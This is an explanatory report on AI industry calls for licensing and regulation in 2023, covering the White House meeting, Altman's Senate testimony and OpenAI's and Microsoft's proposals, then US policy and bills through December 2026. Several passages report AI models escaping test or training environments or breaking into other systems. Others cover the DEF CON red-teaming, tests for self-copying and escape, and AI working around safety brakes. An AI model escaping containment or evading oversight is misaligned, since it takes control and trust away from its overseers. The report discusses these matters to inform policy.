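# AI industry leaders' calls for regulation in spring 2023

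## The White House meeting of May 4, 2023

At a White House meeting on May 4, 2023, the government told four chief executives what it expected of them. Later that month, the heads of leading American AI companies called on governments to regulate the most powerful systems their companies were building. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee on May 16 for government licensing of such systems. OpenAI and Microsoft followed with written proposals on May 22 and May 25. Critics suspected that the companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors.

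### Background and terms

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. Other companies hurried to build chatbots into their products, and investors put billions of dollars into AI startups, as McCabe reported in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did so. They also asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause.

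No US statute specifically covered such models. General laws on consumer protection, competition and discrimination still applied, and in late April four federal agencies had jointly announced that they would use them against harms from AI. The administration's guidance consisted of a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) and an AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023). Both were voluntary, as MeriTalk noted in *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The European Union was already negotiating an AI Act.

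Three terms recur in the debate. A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves as the basis for many different applications. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. The term was still new enough to need explaining when *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023) defined it for readers on the morning of the meeting. A *frontier model* is a foundation model that matches or exceeds the most capable level reached so far, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. *Licensing* means requiring a company to get government permission, which can be withdrawn, before it develops or releases a covered AI model.

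### What the two sides told each other

The closed-door meeting in the Roosevelt Room lasted more than an hour, by McCabe's account. The main record is a readout that the White House published the same day. It lists ten officials: Vice President Kamala Harris, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, science adviser Arati Prabhakar, Chief of Staff Jeff Zients, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, domestic policy head Susan Rice, economic policy head Lael Brainard, White House counsel Stuart Delery, and senior aides Bruce Reed and Mike Donilon. The companies sent Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic, so the four companies were not wholly independent of one another.

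The discussion covered how much companies should disclose about their systems to policymakers and the public, how to evaluate whether a system is safe and does what its maker says it does, and how to secure systems against attackers. The companies were furthest behind on disclosure. OpenAI and others kept their training data secret, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doubted that they could reconstruct it in useful detail even if a law required disclosure. *Joe Biden and Kamala Harris meet with Big Tech CEOs* (Euronews, 2023) quotes her as saying "that just isn't done" in tech culture.

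Harris told the executives that the private sector has an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of its products and that every company must obey existing law, according to her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023). President Joe Biden, who dropped in briefly, told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He then asked the executives, whose own conduct was at issue, to "educate us" on what protections society most needed.

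The executives promised very little. According to the readout, they agreed with officials that safeguards needed more work, and they committed to "continue engaging with the Administration". The readout includes no deadline, no test that a model must pass, and no promise to hold anything back from release.

The readout also contains no request by an executive for a law, a regulator or a license. This is weak evidence of what people said in the closed meeting, because the White House chose what to include. But reports at the time by McCabe, Euronews and MeriTalk mention no such request either. Harris is the only participant on record as raising legislation. Her statement said that she and Biden were committed to "advancing potential new regulations and supporting new legislation". Altman told reporters afterwards that the two sides were "surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen",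 according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*. He proposed licensing to the Senate twelve days later.

The White House did not invite Meta, the owner of Facebook. An administration official explained that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products, according to Mollman's *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (2023). The choice was defensible by that criterion: Meta was spending heavily on AI, but its chief technology officer expected to bring generative AI to market only by December. However, products on sale are a poor measure of a company's capacity to train large models. Within months the White House was dealing with Meta as well.

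### The measures announced that day

Hours before the executives arrived, the White House announced three measures in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25. The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft rules that summer on how federal agencies may buy and use AI. Seven developers had also agreed to open their models to public testing in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. None of these measures restricted what companies could build or sell, although federal purchasing rules can influence the market indirectly. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Euronews that the White House needed to act more strongly because companies were already building these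 systems into thousands of consumer applications.

The DEF CON test was the nearest thing to an outside check. It used *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its faults before malicious attackers do. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. They produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organizers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, and names Microsoft as another participant. Meta took part, though it had not attended the White House meeting three months earlier.

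ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that participants tried to elicit political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and claims of sentience, among other things. The organizers published their findings in 2024. The chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their own rules, but participants easily got them to make false statements, including arithmetic errors. That result bears more on everyday reliability than on the dangers that had worried the signatories of the pause letter.

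The White House had promised that thousands of people would evaluate the models "thoroughly". Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had doubted this in advance, expecting "one kind of big burst" that would probably be less thorough than a prolonged audit. Her doubt is supported by the number of conversations, 17,000, which comes to about a hundred for each model on each topic if spread evenly. Crouse reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) that the organizers passed the data to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. However, no company had committed to act on the data.

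### From the commitments of 2023 to the Accord of 2026

The engagement that the executives had promised in May first produced a text on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House a set of *voluntary commitments*, public promises that no statute obliges a company to make. They promised to test new models before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, to label AI-generated audio and images, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The testing promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so it excluded GPT-4. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, made similar promises in September.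 Companies faced no punishment for breaking the commitments, as The Verge pointed out in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

Biden went beyond promises on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The order set a *compute threshold*, a legal line based on the amount of computation used to train a model, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, several times the usual outside estimates for GPT-4. The requirements fell well short of licensing because companies didn't need permission to go ahead.

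The duty lasted under fifteen months, until President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. This review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Biden's order had compelled companies to share test results, so the new order is not quite the full circle that PPC Land called it in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

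The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump signed the accord with Pichai, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had sent Nadella in 2023, did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other people's systems, as Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

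Each signatory agreed to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in fields such as biosecurity and for attempts to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as worded in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

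The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with Trump's AI task force on December 3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" for its board committee to have met to review compliance.

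| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| What the promise covers | Chiefly new models, before release | A company's controls, during training and use |
| Outside check | Some testing by independent experts | An external auditor whom the company hires |
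| Role for the board | None | A committee of independent directors |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities and limits | None among the four layers |
| Legal penalty for a breach | None | None |

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 promises on verification because it requires each company to have an auditor and a board committee check whether it has kept its commitments, a job nobody had in 2023. But the auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. The minimum standards are internal and due a month after the auditor is to be in place, and there is no deadline for the audit itself, as Stan observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Outsiders may also learn less than before, because under the four layers the auditor's findings go to the board, with no provision for publishing them.

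The government's own role is to supervise, without legal force. Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Clayton also helps run a working group on the Accord, and one of his deputies on the task force is building a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and other failures. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not name a penalty. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding" and has said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures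 into law, but new laws were not on the agenda when the task force first met.

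## The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Altman suggested to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law that the government could require licenses and tests for the development and release of AI models above a set level of capability. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that senators of both parties welcomed the idea. Several regretted that Congress had never regulated social media and wanted to act earlier this time. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

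Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of current AI systems. All three wanted regulation, but they disagreed about what the government should regulate.

### Three plans

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. Second, he proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Third, he proposed independent audits, in which outside experts would judge whether a model meets the standards.

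Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, and public money for research on making AI trustworthy. He later told Senator Mazie Hirono that a developer would have to make a safety case, arguing that its system's benefits outweigh the harms, and that qualified outside scientists would check the argument before the developer got a license.

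Altman and Marcus both supported licensing but would have applied it to different systems. Altman would have required a license based on what a model can do, while Marcus worried most about systems that reach something like 100 million people without outside review. A mediocre chatbot with a huge audience would need Marcus's review but might never need Altman's license. Because Altman's plan covered development, it could apply to a dangerous model that a laboratory kept for its own use, which would not be covered by a review that began with mass deployment.

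Montgomery asked for *precision regulation*, IBM's name for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses, and companies would have to assess their systems for bias and other effects in those uses. Companies would also have to tell consumers when they are dealing with a machine. She said this approach was very consistent with the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorted AI products by risk.

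Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Christina Montgomery of IBM whether the United States should have an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she answered. She said existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present harms. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." He then pressed her to encourage Congress to design one. She said yes, dropping her earlier objection, but still spoke of a government with the skills and resources to regulate "the uses of the technology".

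Hirono pointed out the weakness of regulating AI by its use. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to classify by use in advance. Regulating uses works better for a system built for one job, such as screening loan applicants, where a regulator knows the likely harm and the company responsible. Altman's plan, by contrast, would do nothing about harm from a less capable model in a sensitive job.

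| | Altman, OpenAI | Marcus | Montgomery, IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Models above a threshold of capabilities | Systems deployed on a very large scale | High-risk uses |
| New agency | Yes, with power to revoke licenses | Yes, with power to recall products | First no, then a qualified yes |
| License | Yes | Yes, after a safety case | For some tools, "potentially" |
| Check before release | Set tests and independent audits | Review by outside scientists | The company's own impact assessment |
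| Pause in training | No | Preferred limits on mass deployment | Doubted that it was practical |

### How a license would work

Graham compared the proposed license to one for a nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without permission. He asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, and Altman agreed that it clearly should.

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to attempt a legal definition of which models would need a license. Altman offered two. The easiest was a compute threshold, and Biden's executive order later used a threshold of this kind. Lawmakers would have to lower it as more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. He preferred a *capability threshold*, based on what a model can do, which he considered more accurate but harder to set. Developers of less capable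 models, including startups and open-source projects, would face lighter rules.

Ossoff then asked which capabilities should count. Altman suggested the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence" what people do or believe. He had told Hawley earlier that existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited an experiment in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. The persuasion criterion is far too broad to serve as a legal threshold, because GPT-4 might already have needed a license if it were read literally.

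Senator Hirono told Altman that she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. He replied that it was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted licensing as the field approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, which he said might take a long time. His most demanding proposal would therefore not have applied to any product OpenAI was selling at the time. For present problems, such as fake photographs, he suggested a simpler rule requiring labels on generated images.

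Altman put the plan in writing on June 22, 2023, in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), his answers to the senators' follow-up questions. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable foundation models, those likely to surpass models already shown to be safe. Developers would register these models and disclose information about them so that policymakers could follow progress at the frontier and design rules in time, and the government would have to keep that information secure. Licensed companies might have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. He compared this to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

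The licensing plan in Altman's written answers was milder than the one he had given Kennedy. It did not include a new agency, a power to revoke licenses or an independent audit, and it had the licensee assess the risks. Altman may simply have been brief, and he did not retract his testimony in the answers. But a license that depends on the company's own assessment is a much weaker control than one that depends on passing a government test.

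Altman also acknowledged two open questions: how to define the covered models precisely and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily. Ossoff had asked him the first question five weeks earlier. In the meantime, Altman saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing before deployment, marking the origin of content, and trust and safety. Companies made such commitments at the White House in July.

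### The alternative of a pause

Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported the six-month pause that the March open letter had demanded. Altman did not support it. He testified that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it, and that it was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He objected that a fixed pause left open what should happen when it ended, and wanted audits and safety standards to decide whether a company may proceed. He expected that developers would someday find something they did not understand and would need to stop, but he saw no reason to stop yet.

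Marcus had signed the letter, though he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted developers to make good safety cases before deploying AI on a very large scale, while research continued. Booker said that nobody was going to pause because there was no organization to enforce a pause, and Marcus agreed.

Altman's objection to a fixed pause is reasonable, but it makes the case for licensing depend on the tests a model must pass. A license that requires passing them effectively pauses any model that fails. If nobody has set the tests, the developer decides when to stop, as OpenAI did in 2023.

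### Could an agency run the system?

An agency that licenses the development of a model must decide before the model exists. It can examine the planned computation, the developer's security and the test results of earlier models, but it cannot test the new model. Altman obscured this limit when he told Hawley that the important thing was standards "that a model needs to pass before training".

Developers can predict only some of a model's abilities in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) described how the company forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. The forecasts covered general measures, such as how well the model predicts text and how many programming problems it solves. The report acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict, and a regulator cannot safely infer from a general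 trend whether a model will be able to help design a pathogen. A capability threshold can therefore govern release, but a license for development needs a substitute that the agency can measure in advance, and the obvious candidate is the amount of computation used in training.

Altman said in his written answers that an internal OpenAI safety board gave special review to models likely to have much greater or newer abilities, often because OpenAI had used far more computation to train them. OpenAI was therefore selecting models for review partly by the amount of computation, which Altman had called the easiest criterion but perhaps not the best.

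After training, an agency can test a model's capabilities directly. Working instructions for something dangerous prove that the model has the ability, but a failure to produce them may only mean that the testers used the wrong questions or tools. Someone also has to decide which result is good enough. Kennedy asked Altman for a specific list of the tests that a model must pass before deployment, and Altman did not supply one. He enclosed the system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks and OpenAI's safeguards, and described a process. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of requests in a risk category that a model should refuse. At other times it relied on judgment, and stopped when its understanding of the risks had "converged". The leading company therefore had no fixed set of tests that a government could adopt.

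The best-known case for regulating AI models before release is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues), published in July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave three reasons why ordinary rules, enforced after harm occurs, would fail for frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and the abilities spread quickly when others copy or steal the model. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and powers to enforce compliance, possibly including licenses. Employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind wrote the paper with academics and policy researchers, so it is not independent support for what OpenAI had asked for. The argument does not depend on who made it, however, because a fine comes too late when the harm is severe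 and the company cannot recall the model.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that the government could carry out licensing. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, explains that licensing needs a dedicated agency and either clear criteria for who qualifies or standards for tests before release. Creating these would take months, if not years. The brief also warns that a license could make AI less safe, because its costs would fall hardest on groups with few resources, including some that do useful safety research, and would strengthen a handful of rich companies. Milder rules such as registration, disclosure and audits face many of the same difficulties.

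The delay was a good reason not to rely on licensing alone in 2023, but it was also a reason to start building the agency. The strength of the second objection depends on the threshold. One set well above GPT-4 would have exempted nearly everyone except a few large companies, but one based on a model's ability to persuade could have covered university laboratories. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that governments begin with broad safety principles under close supervision and write detailed rules as testing improves. This would let regulation begin without the missing tests, but supervisors would have an even harder job because they would have to judge each company's methods without a checklist.

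Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor and state attorney general, warned mainly that regulators could lack expertise. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people.

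Staffing was still a problem three years later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under a licensing system, an understaffed agency would hold models back instead of letting them through. That is safer if the models are dangerous, but if most of them are not, it delays them needlessly, and companies would press the agency to approve models it had barely examined.

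### What Congress did next

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, in September 2023. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to register information about its models, manage risks, test before deployment, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

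The outline went further than Altman had asked. It named GPT-4, which he had wanted to leave out, as an example of a sophisticated general-purpose model. It also covered high-risk uses, combining his approach with Montgomery's. But it was not a bill and set no threshold, so, like Altman's proposal, it did not settle the question of definition.

The two senators' bills since then have been narrower. In June 2023 they had already proposed denying AI companies the legal immunity that online platforms have for their users' posts, an idea from Hawley's questions about lawsuits at the hearing, but Congress did not pass the bill. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of harmful incidents, including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from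 erecting guardrails* (2026). A developer could not deploy a covered model without joining the program and giving the department the information it requests. This requirement is weaker than a license because the developer would have to submit to the tests but would not need the department to approve the results.

A year later the senators pressed for a vote. Their letter to congressional leaders cited recent break-ins by AI agents and concluded that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the danger a hoax. Kennedy, who had asked Altman for a plan in 2023, prepared his own bill for an AI "kill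 switch", but leaders had scheduled no vote on it or the competing bills (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. Companies could release a model unless the government objected, whereas a license would require them to wait for approval. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Even this version failed to win agreement in time. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the impasse on September 29, the day Trump and the companies signed their voluntary Accord.

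Licensing returned in early December 2026 with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the current bills to Altman's original proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models.

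They differ over who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two rely on independent verification organizations. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of her bill would have the government license those verifiers but not the AI developers. That version also used a compute threshold, the definition Altman had called easy, rather than the one he preferred. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as in Biden's order, with further duties for companies above certain levels of revenue and spending, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

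The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling development as well as release. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources used to build them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, but emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

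As of December 2026, no federal law requires a license to develop or release an AI model. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

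## OpenAI's and Microsoft's written proposals

Altman had asked the Senate to create a national license for AI. Six days later, on May 22, he, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever argued in a short blog post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), that the most powerful systems would eventually need an international authority as well. They used *superintelligence* to mean future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI* (2023) followed three days later and dealt with more immediate problems. In it, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed Altman's license and described what a company would have to do to get one.

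### OpenAI's post of May 22

*Governance of superintelligence* called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It gave no probability, but a serious possibility was enough for its argument, since an international authority would take years to build. The forecast would also look less bold if AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859, as Landymore reportedly wrote in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), though that claim needs confirmation.

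OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" called for the leading developers to coordinate, so that safety work could keep up and society had time to adjust. It suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or that developers could agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year, with a new organization to back the agreement. The post gave neither a rate nor a unit. Without a unit, nobody can tell whether a developer has broken the limit, because a new model may be much better than the last at programming and no better at biology. OpenAI did not suggest a unit until November 2026.

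OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" proposed an international organization something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The organization would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as computation. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set levels of security. It would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

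Companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then impose the rules themselves. This order is practical because companies can act within weeks, while a treaty takes years. However, "Governance of superintelligence" sets no date or triggering event for the move from promises to law, so a company could stop after the voluntary step without breaking any commitment.

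OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" would exempt companies and open-source projects from licenses and audits below a "significant capability threshold". It described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies, and warned that applying similar standards to much weaker models would water down the focus on superintelligence. GPT-4 would therefore be exempt, as in Altman's testimony. A high threshold suits an inspectorate that can monitor only a few sites, but like Altman's license, it leaves out weaker models used in sensitive jobs.

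The post also called for research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which it called an open question. In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that OpenAI had no way to control such a system, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. OpenAI set up a team under the two men to find one, and dissolved it in May 2024 when they left. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the problem well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

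"Governance of superintelligence" gives two reasons for building the technology despite these risks. OpenAI expected it to lead to a much better world, and saw early signs of this in education, creative work and personal productivity. The company also thought that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult, because the potential gains are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

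That last argument also counts against the proposal itself. An authority that must find every project above a threshold needs much the same surveillance as a ban on those projects. Developers have less reason to hide than under a ban because the authority may let them continue, but this advantage shrinks when it refuses permission, which is when hiding would matter most.

### The IAEA comparison

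The IAEA mainly checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare this material, and inspectors verify the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. After missing Iraq's secret pre-1991 weapons program, the agency gained wider access to information and sites, but only in countries that accept an additional protocol.

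The IAEA cannot force its way into a site or punish a government. If it finds a breach, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. The authority OpenAI proposed could restrict deployment, so it would be considerably stronger than the IAEA, on which OpenAI modeled it.

The strongest part of the comparison is tracking a scarce physical input. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. A frontier model needs a large data center, and OpenAI thought that tracking computation and energy use "could go a long way". Smith said the machine Microsoft had built for OpenAI in Iowa had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training. A company can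 hardly hide a machine that large from the chipmaker or the electricity supplier.

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure that physics keeps fairly stable, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, as Altman had acknowledged to Ossoff. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who commented that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains rather than more computation. Each time an inspectorate lowered its threshold to keep up with these gains, it would have more sites to inspect.

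Inspectors could also look at the wrong stage of a model's development. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that progress comes from ever larger *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's later figures contradict this, but the point about other methods remains correct.

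A trained model is also much easier to move than plutonium. Its weights are a computer file, and Smith called it "currently trivial" to take them across borders. An inspector could account for every chip in a country and still not know who had a copy of the model.

The politics differ too. The nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons and required the other members to accept inspection. An AI authority would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead the field and have the most power to refuse.

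In June 2023, a scathing commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, concluded that if the alarmists are right about AI and rely on an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed". The IAEA's record lends this some support. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency had found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations as early as 1992, so the failure was mostly one of enforcement.

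The best reply is that imperfect inspection is still useful. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many experts feared in the 1960s, and inspections have often given other governments years of warning. Warning would also be valuable for AI, as long as frontier training needs huge data centers. But this reply doesn't fully answer the objection, whose premise is that the alarmists are right. The world has survived nine nuclear powers but might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence. The IAEA is a reasonable model for finding out what developers are doing. To stop them, the authority OpenAI proposed would need powers that governments have never given the IAEA.

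### Microsoft's five points

Smith presented the blueprint in Washington on May 25 to an audience that included members of Congress. It relied mostly on national law, and parts of it required no new legislation.

Smith first proposed building on the government's AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Microsoft promised to apply it to all its AI services. Smith also asked for an executive order requiring companies that sell the federal government AI for critical decisions to declare that they follow the framework. The government could collect these declarations easily, but they would only be the vendors' own claims. Microsoft also promised that experts independent of the product team, who could still be Microsoft employees, would red-team high-risk systems before deployment.

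The second point was "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. Smith compared them to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854. The government would decide which systems need brakes, developers would build them in, and operators would test them regularly. These systems could run only in licensed data centers, whose operators could also intervene.

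Smith acknowledged that a sufficiently capable AI might work around its brakes, but answered that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight. This was a fair description of the models of 2023, but it could not show that brakes would work on later ones. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

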